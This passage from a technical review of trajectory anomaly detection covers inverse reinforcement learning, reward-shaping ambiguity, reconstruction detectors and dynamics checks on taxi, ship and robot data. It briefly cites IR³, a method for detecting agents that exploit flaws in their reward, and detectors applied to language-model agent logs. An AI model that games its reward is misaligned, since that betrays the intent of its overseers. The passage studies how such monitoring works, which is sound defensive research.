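Oh and Iyengar estimate Z from sampled trajectories. Their reward network has 10 outputs, or heads, each trained on its own resample of the demonstrations. A second network is a policy that generates background trajectories for comparison. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose one head at random.
2. Run the policy to generate new background trajectories, and add them to those from earlier rounds.
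3. Adjust the head to raise the reward along the demonstrations and lower it along the background trajectories.
4. Train the policy to collect more of the updated reward.

The policy is still learning, so it generates some trajectories more often than the maximum-entropy model would. Oh and Iyengar correct for this by giving each trajectory an importance weight of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the policy generates it. In the two-command example, a policy that picks commands at random generates each sequence with probability 0.25. The weights are 29.6 for two rights, 10.9 for each mixed order and 4 for two lefts, and their average is Z. The estimate of Z is less stable if the policy commands right 95% of the time. That policy issues two lefts only once in 400 runs on average, and such a run has a weight of 400, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes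 one.

To generate trajectories, the software must also compute the state that follows each action. This is easy with GPS data if the action is a velocity, because the current position and velocity determine the next position. But a simulator that did only this would let taxis drive through buildings. The reward network could then learn to recognise roads, which is easier than recognising a suspicious route.

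Once trained, the detector gives each step a normality score:

n(s, a) = (mean reward across the heads − average reward of all observations) / standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose the robot's steps have an average reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A left command with a mean reward of 0.8 then scores (0.8 − 2) / 0.5 = −2.4. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for some people having more regular habits than others. A trajectory's score is the average of its step scores. In one GeoLife trip with a detour, the score fell along the detour and recovered on the way back, so step-by-step scoring can help locate an anomaly.

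Oh and Iyengar flag a score below −2. A stricter version of the detector also requires the standard deviation between the heads' rewards to be no more than 1.5. This should prevent some false alarms, but heads trained on different resamples may give the most varied rewards in unfamiliar states, which is where an anomalous agent may go. The limit could therefore suppress the alarm if the robot enters the storeroom. Oh and Iyengar suggest passing uncertain cases to a human, which would avoid this problem. Because the limit applies to raw rewards, it can also be stricter for one person than for another.

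### Results on GeoLife and Porto

For GeoLife, Oh and Iyengar used the 10 people with the most trajectories, leaving out trajectories shorter than 100 steps. The anomalies were other people's trajectories, plus some unusual trips labelled by hand. For Porto, they defined trips longer than 50 minutes as anomalies. They cut the ends off these trips so a detector could not identify them by length alone.

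Each cell below gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall (the share of anomalies caught) and F1 score. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal examples, and the autoencoders detect anomalies by their reconstruction error.

| Method | GeoLife, 5% anomalies | GeoLife, 10% anomalies | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.083 / 0.620 / 0.146 | 0.154 / 0.610 / 0.245 | 0.478 / 0.483 / 0.481 |
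| One-class SVM | 0.079 / 0.570 / 0.139 | 0.168 / 0.620 / 0.263 | 0.474 / 0.491 / 0.482 |
| Feed-forward autoencoder | 0.099 / 0.650 / 0.171 | 0.173 / 0.660 / 0.274 | 0.873 / 0.521 / 0.652 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.112 / 0.690 / 0.192 | 0.199 / 0.720 / 0.312 | 0.871 / 0.555 / 0.678 |
| Inferred reward | 0.158 / 0.810 / 0.264 | 0.314 / 0.850 / 0.458 | 0.924 / 0.566 / 0.702 |
| Inferred reward, heads agree | 0.178 / 0.810 / 0.292 | 0.353 / 0.840 / 0.495 | 0.936 / 0.534 / 0.680 |

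On GeoLife, scoring with the inferred reward detected more anomalies than the other methods and raised fewer false alarms per anomaly detected, but there were still many false alarms. Every user's recall is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests 10 anomalies per user. For the first user, at the 5% rate, the stricter version detected 8 of them with 45 alarms. The other 37 alarms were false, and they covered about one in five of the user's normal trajectories.

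The Porto results are weaker evidence that inferring a reward helps. The basic version beat the recurrent autoencoder by only 0.024 in F1, and the stricter version scored almost the same as the autoencoder. Most of the anomalies were cross-town trips, so the test measured whether a detector could recognise an unusual but legitimate destination from the first part of the journey.

### Inferring values to judge progress

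In *Online Trajectory Anomaly Detection Based on Intention Orientation*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of rising state values that OIL-AD later adopted. They reason that normal agents may take different routes to different places but progress towards their goals in a similar way. Their method, IO-TAD, infers a reward function, calculates state values from it and checks whether they rise along the trajectory. It improved F1 by up to 18.1% over comparable methods.

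The code that Wang and colleagues released turns GPS records into moves on a grid, groups trips by destination and infers rewards with a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy model. It creates three kinds of test anomaly: trips to the wrong destination, detours and random walks.

IO-TAD derives its state values from a reward, whereas OIL-AD trains a network to produce rising numbers. Deriving values from a reward requires knowing where each move leads. This is simple in a grid, where a move east leads to the next cell east, but an observer has no such rule for what a robot's motor commands do on an unfamiliar floor.

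### Learning from worse driving

Bastola and colleagues avoid Z by learning from comparisons between trajectories. Their method, TRAP, starts with a competent driving policy in a simulator and adds different amounts of noise to it. It ranks the resulting drives on the assumption that more noise means worse driving, then trains a reward function to give the better drive in each pair a higher total. The predicted probability that drive j is better than drive i is

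exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))).

If the totals are 5 and 3, the first drive has a 0.88 probability of being the better one. The denominator has only two terms, so there is no need to sum over every possible drive. But the ranking mainly provides information about clumsy driving, and a taxi driver who takes a deliberate detour may still drive smoothly.

TRAP then uses a second kind of supervision, the simulator's label for whether each drive ended in a crash or left the road. Bastola and colleagues call either outcome the worst-case terminus. They cut a random length from the end of each drive, then make several shorter copies of the drives that ended badly, all with the same label. DistilBERT, a small language model they adapt to read driving data, learns to predict the bad ending from the sensor readings, actions and inferred rewards. Training on the shortened copies makes it rely on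 early signs of trouble.

TRAP was trained on 5,000 drives and tested on more than 14,000. Simple rules labelled a test drive as anomalous if it included behaviour such as zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, straddling lanes or tailgating. TRAP had an F1 score of 82.2% and an AUROC of 0.90. The F1 score was 68.8% for an isolation forest and 65.6% for a recurrent network trained on the same crash labels.

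The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous. Flagging every drive would give an F1 of 61.1%, so TRAP's lead is smaller than its F1 alone suggests. The isolation forest, which had no crash labels, beat TRAP in some conditions. With medium simulated interference from fog, dust and sunlight, it scored 83.4% and TRAP scored 81.4%. Bastola and colleagues do not test TRAP without the inferred reward, so it is unclear how much the reward improves on using the crash labels alone.

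Their reproduction of Oh and Iyengar's method had an F1 of only 41.1%, worse than flagging everything. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for chance and −1 for decisions that are always wrong, was −0.491. Reversing its decisions would have given a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.42, so the scores did separate many of the drives, but in the wrong direction. The reproduction may have had a fault, because Bastola and colleagues searched for the threshold with the highest F1, and a search that included flagging everything would have reached 61.1%.

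### Inputs beyond normal demonstrations

None of these methods fully fits the problem in which the observer has only normal demonstrations.

| Method | Additional inputs |
|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | A map showing where each turn leads and the features of each road |
| Oh and Iyengar | A way to generate new trajectories during training |
| IO-TAD | A rule for where each move leads |
| TRAP | A simulator, a driving policy to run with added noise, a ranking of the drives and crash labels |

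The extra inputs that Oh and Iyengar's method and IO-TAD need are easy to obtain for records of movement, because the encoding of the actions can supply them. TRAP needs much more, including labelled failures to train on. Bastola and colleagues describe it as unsupervised for anomalies because it never trains on the labels for zigzagging or tailgating.

An observer could try to learn a transition model from the recordings and generate trajectories with it. However, the generating policy starts out almost random, so the model would soon have to predict the effects of commands that normal robots rarely give. Inverse Q-learning avoids repeatedly retraining a policy, but when Wang and colleagues apply it to intermediate goals, they still assume that the transitions between those goals are known. *Sequential Adversarial Anomaly Detection for One-Class Event Data* (Zhu, Yuchi and colleagues, 2019)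 addresses the reverse problem, in which only anomalous sequences, such as fraudulent card transactions, are available.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The main objection to scoring by an inferred reward is that very different rewards fit the same behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues note that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Under their model, a zero reward would make both commands equally likely, so it doesn't fit a robot that strongly prefers right, but many other rewards do.

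Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a large family of them. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through the proof. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

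Bonuses that are not based on a potential can change behaviour. Klassen cites an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles. If the bonus had been the change in a potential, with no discounting, the agent would have lost on one half of the circle whatever it gained on the other.

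The table uses the five-cell corridor again, with a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and γ = 0.9. It compares the original reward with two versions shaped by potentials A and B. Potential A is the state value of each cell, from 0.729 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 4. Potential B is 8, 6, 4 and 2 in cells 1 to 4. Both potentials are 0 in cell 5, where the run ends.

| Cell | Command | Original reward | With potential A | With potential B |
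|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | −0.07 | −0.8 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | −0.15 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 3 | Left | 0 | −0.17 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | Left | 0 | −0.19 | 1.6 |

For example, going right from cell 2 with potential B adds 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4. Right is the optimal command in every cell under all three rewards. In cell 2, its Q-value exceeds left's by 0.15 in each case.

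The per-step rewards differ greatly, though. The original reward gives no sign of a wrong turn until the robot fails to arrive. Potential A penalises every left command immediately, which is ideal for a detector. With potential B, a left command earns a higher reward than a right one in every cell.

A normal robot commands right four times, whereas a second robot alternates between right and left and ends up back in cell 1.

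| Reward | Normal robot, average per step | Alternating robot, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0 |
| With potential A | 0 | −0.08 |
| With potential B | −2.05 | −0.70 |

A detector that flags low average rewards would rank the two robots correctly with the first two rewards and incorrectly with the third. Oh and Iyengar standardise the score, which cancels an added constant or a change of scale but does not correct this reversal. Their training objective sums undiscounted rewards, so the matching shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The sum of this term over a trajectory depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, so trips between the same two places provide no information about the potentials in between.

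This doesn't mean that training is likely to produce something like potential B. Oh and Iyengar's prior favours small network weights, which probably discourages large and unnecessary rewards. Their GeoLife results also show that the learned rewards were informative. Either shaping or a programming error might explain the reversed scores in Bastola and colleagues' reproduction.

### Choosing a score that shaping cannot change

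In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), whether ambiguity in the reward matters depends on what the reward is for. Any of the three rewards will do if the aim is only to find the optimal policy for the same corridor, but an observer who wants to score individual steps can't use them interchangeably.

One remedy is to score completed runs by their discounted total. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₁), to every run that starts in state s₁ and reaches cell 5, so it cannot change their order. With potential B, the direct run totals −7.27, while a run with one step back totals −7.41 and correctly ranks lower. However, the observer has to wait for the run to end and cannot use this method on a robot that never reaches cell 5.

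Another option is to compare each action with the alternatives in the same state. Potential-based shaping shifts all their Q-values equally, so the gaps between them stay the same. This comparison also works for unfinished runs. However, it removes much of the reason for inferring a reward, because if agents choose by a softmax over their Q-values, the gaps are differences in log-probability, which a cloned policy already provides.

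The remaining advantage is in states that normal agents never visit, where the data constrain the reward least. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour identifies a reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes to state-action pairs that the agent never reaches. Generalising to those pairs therefore requires assumptions. Ziebart and colleagues assume that a mile of a given type of road has the same reward everywhere, which is plausible for taxis. A flexible neural network has no such constraint built in, so the reward it infers for the storeroom may be little better than a cloned policy's prediction there.

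### When an observer can identify the reward

Stronger assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state and the agent chooses actions by a softmax. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the condition under which the policy then determines the reward up to an added constant. The condition is that shaping produces another state-only reward only when the potential is the same in every state.

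The corridor meets this condition. For the shaped reward to depend only on the cell, the added term must be the same for left and right, so the two cells they lead to must have the same potential. From cell 1, left leads back to cell 1 and right leads to cell 2, so cells 1 and 2 must match. From cell 2, the commands lead to cells 1 and 3, so these must match too. Repeating this for the remaining cells shows that all five have the same potential. On a circular corridor with six cells, odd and even cells could have different potentials, and the ambiguity would remain.

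This result requires the exact policy, transition model and discount factor, none of which the observer has. The leftover constant can also matter. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, notes that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Adding 1 to every reward raises the total for a long detour more than for a short route, but does not change a standardised average per step.

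Other approaches use different information:

- **Several tasks.** Combining behaviour from more than one task reduces the ambiguity, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* explains. Recordings of robots on several floors would help if their goal stayed the same.
- **Sparsity.** *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that fit a policy and chooses among them using assumptions such as sparsity, meaning that most rewards are zero. This would suit a robot paid on arrival, but not one that pays a cost for every step.
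- **A reference policy.** *IR³* (2026), a method for detecting agents that exploit flaws in their reward, learns to pick out an agent's trajectory from a set generated mostly by a reference policy. Z cancels in this comparison, and the method identifies the reward of a whole trajectory up to a constant for each starting prompt. It does not determine how to divide that reward among the steps.

An observer could adapt the last approach by using normal robots as the reference and comparing a suspect robot with them. That would require many recordings of the suspect, so it would be more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one.

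Even a reward that the data identify uniquely may not describe the agent's goal, because these results assume that the state includes everything the agent responds to. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the state is incomplete, the learned reward can also reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, if normal robots back away from people near a doorway and the log omits the people, the observer may infer a negative reward for approaching the doorway. A robot that drives straight through when nobody is there would then get a low score, even though its behaviour is normal.

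## Judging routes by subgoals and reconstruction

An observer can also judge a trajectory by its reconstruction error, without estimating rewards or values. A model trained to reconstruct trajectories using only normal examples should reconstruct unfamiliar ones less accurately, but *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes this only as a tendency.

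### Compressing and rebuilding a trajectory

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. In an LSTM autoencoder, both parts are long short-term memory networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward, so they can handle trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose every normal run of the corridor robot has 20 commands, exactly one of which is "left". The code then needs only one number, the step at which that command occurs, and the decoder learns to produce runs with one "left" command. The patrolling robot's run has 8 "left" commands. The decoder can match at most one of these, so it gets at least 7 of the 20 commands wrong.

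The method depends on the code being too limited to describe anomalies. With a code of 20 numbers, an autoencoder could store every command and copy any run perfectly, including the patrol. Even one number could hold all the commands in its decimal places. Training on normal runs doesn't prevent this, because perfect copying also minimizes the error on them.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Online Anomalous Trajectory Detection with Deep Generative Sequence Modeling*, object that an ordinary autoencoder assigns each trip a code without learning which codes are normal. A detour gets a code of its own, and a flexible decoder may rebuild the detour from it. Their method, GM-VSAE, models the codes of the training trips as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster represents a type of route, such as downtown streets or the highways outside the centre. To score a new trip, GM-VSAE ignores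 the trip's own code and calculates how likely the decoder would be to generate the trip from the centre of each cluster:

s(T) = 1 − max exp(ln p(T | μ_c) / n), where the maximum runs over all clusters c.

Here μ_c is the centre of cluster c and n is the number of points in the trip. The exponential is the geometric mean of the points' probabilities, so a trip scores 0 if the model predicts every point with certainty.

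Liu and colleagues tested this on taxi trips in Porto, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. When they moved 10% of a trip three grid cells off its route, GM-VSAE with 20 clusters scored 0.811 and an ordinary sequence autoencoder scored 0.717. The difference was larger when they joined the first 30% of one route to the rest of another, where the scores were 0.662 and 0.396. Both parts of such a trip are familiar, so an ordinary autoencoder may rebuild it easily.

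*Trajectory Anomaly Detection with Language Models* (Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos, 2024) reports a more extreme failure. The study used a simulation of 1,000 people in Atlanta, ten of whom start to behave abnormally, for example by skipping work. Autoencoders rebuilt the abnormal days with less error than many normal days. An ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, which adds noise to the code, both had an F1 score of 0 for all ten people. The training data included the abnormal days, so the models could have learned to rebuild them. But removing those days might not have solved the problem, because many people normally don't work at weekends.

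### Short deviations in long trips

Dividing by trip length makes short and long trips comparable, but it can hide a brief deviation. Suppose GM-VSAE gives each point on a normal trip a probability of 0.9, so the trip scores 0.10. If four points instead have a probability of 0.01, a 40-point trip scores 0.43, but a 400-point trip scores only 0.14, which might be within the normal range.

Mbuya and colleagues found signs of this in the Porto data. Their model, LM-TAD, predicts each grid cell from the cells before it and averages the surprisal over the trip. When they shifted a continuous 10% of a trip three cells away to create a detour, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65. Moving the detour five cells away raised it only to 0.68, but extending the detour to 30% of the trip raised it to 0.96.

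LM-TAD did much better, at 0.91, when the displaced 10% of points were scattered rather than consecutive. The average trip in Liu and colleagues' version of the data has about 44 points, so 10% is about four. Four scattered points can cause eight implausible moves, because the taxi jumps away from its route and back each time, while four consecutive points cause only two.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports similar dilution in the records of language-model agents. Standard detectors, including an isolation forest, had F1 scores below 0.70 when given the average of the numerical representations of an agent's steps.

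One remedy is to examine the surprise of each location as well as the average. In the Atlanta simulation, this picked out unusual first stops of the day, and it can show an investigator where to look. However, using the largest surprise as the score could flag long normal trips, because they have more chances to contain one odd step. Another remedy is to divide the trip into shorter pieces and judge each separately.

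### Partial trips with an unknown destination

Liu and colleagues assume that the observer knows a trip's destination from the start. This is reasonable for a taxi booked through an app, but someone watching a ship may have to guess the destination. An unfinished trip also provides less evidence, and much of the route so far may overlap with normal routes.

*DeCoRTAD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) detects anomalies in unfinished trips whose destination is unknown. One encoder summarises the trip so far, and another uses that summary as context when summarising the current segment, so the same movement can be represented differently depending on what came before it. The encoders are trained together with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. The method saves computation by detecting anomalies in the learned representation instead of generating a path for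 comparison. It improved F1 by 9.31% on average over comparable methods, and by up to 22%.

In live monitoring, an ordinary autoencoder has to reprocess the whole trip whenever a new point arrives, so the total work grows with the square of the trip's length. GM-VSAE and LM-TAD are faster because they only add the new point's contribution to what they have already calculated.

### Scoring each choice of subgoal

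Wang and colleagues (2025) divide long routes into legs. Their Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion model (IHiD) first evaluates where the agent goes next, then how it gets there.

IHiD first builds a graph from the normal trajectories. Every destination becomes a node. Turning points that normal agents use often also become nodes, as long as no two nodes are too close together. A link joins two nodes if some normal trajectory runs between them. The nodes serve as subgoals, so a voyage of several hundred positions becomes a short list of subgoals with a path for each leg.

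To judge the choice of subgoal, IHiD treats the current subgoal g as the state and the next subgoal g′ as the action. It then uses inverse Q-learning, which learns Q-values directly from the demonstrations, to maximise

E[Q(g, g′) − γV(g′)] − (1 − γ)E[V(g₁)] − ψ.

The first average is over the choices of normal agents, and the second is over their starting subgoals. The state value V(g) is ln Σ exp(Q(g, b)), where the sum is over all possible next subgoals b. The reward that the Q-values imply is Q(g, g′) − γV(g′), and ψ is a penalty on these rewards.

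If both averages discount later steps in the same way, most of the V terms cancel along each route. The first two terms then reduce to the average of Q(g, g′) − V(g), which is the log-probability of the agent's choice under a softmax policy. This part of the training therefore has the same effect as behavioural cloning.

IHiD raises an alarm if the Q-value of the chosen subgoal is below a fixed threshold, −1.2 for the Chengdu taxis and −1 for the ships. As with IQ-Learn in general, the demonstrations determine only the gaps between Q-values at the same node, so the same threshold could be stricter at some nodes than at others. Comparing the chosen subgoal's Q-value with those of the alternatives at the same node would be safer.

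### Reconstructing the path between subgoals

If the choice of subgoal passes, IHiD checks the path with a diffusion model. During training, IHiD adds random noise to normal paths in up to 800 small steps, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in order to remove it. The network also receives the subgoals at both ends of the path.

To judge a new path, IHiD adds noise to it, uses the network to remove the noise and calculates the mean squared distance between the original and rebuilt points. The noise blurs the path's details, and the network fills them in with what is typical between those two subgoals. The rebuilt version of a detour should therefore be closer to the normal route than the original was, which produces a large error. IHiD flags the path if the error exceeds 0.18 for a taxi or 0.13 for a ship. Wang and colleagues tuned all the methods they compared for the best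 F1, which requires labelled anomalies that the observer would not have.

Too little noise leaves the detour visible, so the network may rebuild it. If there is too much, the network may return a different normal path from the one the agent took, which increases the error for normal agents. Wang and colleagues list 200 noise steps for the taxis and 600 for the ships. If the noise schedule covers all 800 steps, about 77% of the original signal's amplitude remains after 200 steps and about 10% after 600, so the network has to rely much more on the subgoals for the ships.

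A diffusion model can also generate paths that no vehicle could follow. *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (2025) adds constraints from the physics of motion to identify tracks that break physical laws, which may indicate deception. It attributes false alarms in earlier methods partly to the lack of these constraints. IHiD has no such constraints, but Wang and colleagues suggest adding them, along with road networks.

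### A ship that switches routes

Wang and colleagues illustrate the choice of subgoals with two normal routes from node 7, 7→6→5→2→1 and 7→8→9. A ship that follows 7→8→5→2→1 starts on the second route and joins the first at node 5.

| Leg | Normal route containing it | Choice of subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 7→8 | 7→8→9 | Passes |
| 8→5 | None | Q-value below −1, alarm |
| 5→2 | 7→6→5→2→1 | Passes |
| 2→1 | 7→6→5→2→1 | Passes |

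Only one of the four choices is unusual, and the crossing from 8 to 5 may be short and direct. Averaging over all the ship's positions would dilute this choice, because most of the voyage follows normal routes. IHiD avoids this by evaluating the choice at node 8 separately.

However, the method could miss a switch at a node that both routes share. In another of the paper's examples, normal ships follow 1→2→5→6 or 4→3→2→1. A ship that follows 4→3→2→5→6 changes routes at node 2, but each of its steps appears in a normal route. Since IHiD's state contains only the current subgoal, it would not flag the ship unless the path between two nodes was also odd. Adding the previous subgoal to the state would help, but the observer would then have fewer examples of each combination. The tests largely exclude this case, because Wang and colleagues created switches by joining halves of two trajectories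 at points at least a set distance apart.

### How the two stages divide the work

Wang and colleagues tested IHiD on route switches, small detours between two subgoals, and large detours, which may skip subgoals. They also tested each stage of IHiD alone. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, including those they obtained for earlier methods.

| Method | Chengdu, large detour | Chengdu, small detour | Chengdu, switch | Ships, large detour | Ships, small detour | Ships, switch |
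|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 78.2 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 51.9 |
| GM-VSAE | 80.1 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 44.3 | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| OIL-AD | 67.7 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| DeCoRTAD | 75.2 | 71.1 | 24.9 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| IHiD, subgoals only | 96.6 | 0 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 0 | 89.3 |
| IHiD, reconstruction only | 84.2 | 96.0 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 90.8 | 40.9 |
| IHiD, both | 95.8 | 93.7 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 83.1 |

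Scoring subgoals alone worked best on route switches but missed small detours entirely, because an agent that leaves the route between two nodes still visits the right nodes. Reconstruction alone reached 96.0 on small detours in Chengdu but only 55.9 on switches, where most of the path follows normal routes. Using both stages averaged 90.7, compared with 72.3 for reconstruction alone and 63.1 for subgoals alone.

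The full detector scored lower than the better single stage on every type of anomaly. Some loss is expected because a second alarm can add false alarms, but these cannot fully explain the result for switches in Chengdu. There, the better single stage's F1 of 97.7 requires a recall of at least 95.5%, while the full detector's recall was 91.9%. A detector that raises an alarm whenever either stage does cannot catch fewer anomalies than one stage alone if the thresholds and test trips are the same. Wang and colleagues report keeping the other settings unchanged, so the difference may come from the random choice of test trips, or perhaps the thresholds did change.

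The ablation supports dividing detection between subgoal scoring and reconstruction, but the test anomalies suit this division unusually well. Wang and colleagues defined small detours as deviations between subgoals, so subgoal scoring could not detect them. Real misbehaviour may not divide so clearly between the two methods.

The averaging explanation also fits only some of the earlier methods' results. GM-VSAE caught 68.7% of large detours in Chengdu but only 4.4% of small ones, as expected if averaging dilutes the error from a short deviation. But the LSTM autoencoder caught 98% of the small detours, although more than a third of its alarms were false. A short deviation can evidently still stand out if its reconstruction error is large enough compared with the normal error.

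### Known transitions and subgoals at sea

IHiD relaxes the original problem by assuming that transitions are known and deterministic, but only between subgoals. It does not need the transition model or the agent's precise actions for the path from one subgoal to the next.

The assumption is reasonable for a taxi that can reliably reach the next junction, but more doubtful for a ship that may drift. It also delays the alarm, because the observer learns which subgoal the agent has chosen only when the agent reaches it. A ship travelling at 28 km/h would take more than three and a half hours to complete a 100 km leg.

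Detection also depends on how well the graph's nodes match the places where vehicles turn. Roads keep the Chengdu taxis close to the same turning points, so each node can cover a small area. Ships turn over wider and less regular areas, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's nodes may not match where ships change course. They give this as one reason switches were harder to detect at sea, where the F1 was 83.1, compared with 91.4 in Chengdu.

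Some other maritime detectors form nodes by clustering the points where ships enter, leave or stop within a region, then connect the clusters by the routes between them (Julian, Koh and Bifet, 2026, *Anomaly detection for evolving maritime trajectories with continual learning*). These nodes have a clearer meaning than frequent turning points, but they would leave long legs between nodes to the reconstruction stage.

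Bad weather can also make a detour normal. Kim and colleagues injected detours into Bass Strait voyages by shifting part of each route 2° east, about 170 km at that latitude. Giving OIL-AD wind and wave data raised its average F1 from 0.524 to 0.595 and reduced false alarms from 12.0% to 9.7% of normal voyages. The improvement came from using the weather to rescale the network's internal features, with a gate that allows stronger adjustments in rare conditions. Simply adding the weather to the state didn't help. Kim and colleagues say the same module could work with a reconstruction score. IHiD would need such a module to distinguish storm avoidance from an unexplained detour.

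### Predicting the next location

LM-TAD treats each location in a trip as a word and trains a transformer language model to predict the next location from all the previous ones. The probability of a trip is the product of the probabilities that the model gives its locations. The trip's score is its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per location. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every location a probability of 1.

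The locations can be grid cells or stops such as "work" and "restaurant", and the sequence can begin with a person's identity and the day of the week. These two details let LM-TAD learn that a particular person normally starts Monday at work. In the Atlanta simulation, its F1 was above 0.6 for nine of the ten abnormal people, even though the training data included their abnormal days. On the Porto taxis, where it used only grid cells, it did no better than GM-VSAE overall. That makes sense because, as Azarijoo and colleagues point out, taxis make trips on demand instead of following routines.

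Like scoring only subgoals, describing a day by its stops ignores the route between them. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that this description discards brief events and behaviour in motion, so a driver could take any detour between two expected stops without changing the sequence of stops.

A model that predicts one step ahead can't simply copy its input, because the input doesn't include the next step. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses one-step prediction for the same reason in software monitoring. It also reserves the first part of each window as context and scores only the rest. But movement can still be too easy to predict. Once a taxi has turned onto an unusual street, the next cell along that street is easy to guess, so the prediction error may fall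 back to normal while the detour continues.

Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026), in *STCAD*, instead hide parts of a ship's track and train a model to fill them in. They flag tracks that the model rebuilds badly or that fit no cluster of similar voyages. They applied the method to a year of national records containing billions of messages. Such a model can use positions on both sides of a gap to fill it, which suits a search of old records better than a live alarm. However, visible points on a detour may also let the model infer the hidden ones.

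Julian and colleagues address changes in normal traffic, such as the 51% fall in shipping during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. Their model, CLAISA, forecasts a ship's movements and compares the forecast with what the ship does. Most of the network stays fixed, while small added modules keep learning from new voyages. This design reduced forecasting error by up to 32% and improved anomaly detection on synthetic data. However, the model could also learn to treat a new smuggling route as normal if enough ships use it before anybody investigates.

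Models that predict or reconstruct only positions have the same limitation as detectors that infer actions from movement. A ship several kilometres off its route gets the same score whether its captain steered it there or a current carried it.

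## Checking whether the environment responded as expected

If the recordings include the agent's commands as well as its positions, an observer can tell whether a ship turned off its route or was carried off it by a current. The observer learns from normal demonstrations what each command usually does, then checks whether a suspect agent's commands had their usual effects. This check estimates the transition terms. It requires logged commands because actions inferred from movement always match the movement.

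### Learning what commands do

In the corridor, counting outcomes is enough to estimate their probabilities. Suppose normal robots tried to move right 200 times in cell 3 and slipped 20 times. The estimated probability of a slip is 0.1, so a slip there has a surprise of 2.30 and a successful move has one of 0.11.

Counting fails when states are continuous, because a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same position and speed. The observer can instead train a neural network to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the next state from the current state and command. Apart from a constant, the surprise of the observed next state s′ is

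ln σ + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²).

Training minimises the average of this quantity over normal transitions. Suppose the network predicts that a right command will move the robot 1 m, with a σ of 0.1 m on smooth floor and 0.5 m on a worn patch. If the robot moves only 0.7 m, the second term is 4.5 on the smooth floor but 0.18 on the worn patch, where uneven movement is normal.

### Separating randomness from ignorance

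A single network's predictions may be just as confident in a storeroom that no normal robot ever entered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an ensemble of five networks. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample of transitions, drawn with replacement from the recordings. Their predictions should agree where there is plenty of data and may disagree elsewhere.

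The variance of the ensemble's predictions is the average of the networks' own variances, which measures ordinary randomness, plus the variance of their means, which measures disagreement and indicates gaps in what the networks have learned.

| Place | Predicted movement from five networks (m) | Randomness (m²) | Disagreement (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
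| Worn patch | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Storeroom | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

More recordings would reduce the disagreement about the storeroom but not the randomness on the worn patch.

Disagreement between the networks depends only on the state and the command, not on what happens next, so it cannot reveal a slip. Haider and colleagues therefore score the prediction error. They draw 200 possible next states from each network, compare all 1,000 with the actual next state and take the smallest mean squared error. Using the smallest error worked better than using the largest, median or average.

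Taking the smallest error also means that, where the networks disagree, a response counts as expected if it is close to any one of their predictions. Suppose a wheel jams and the robot moves only 0.2 m. On the smooth floor, none of the predictions is close, so the score is high. In the storeroom, one network predicted 0.2 m, so the score is near zero.

### Tests on simulated robots

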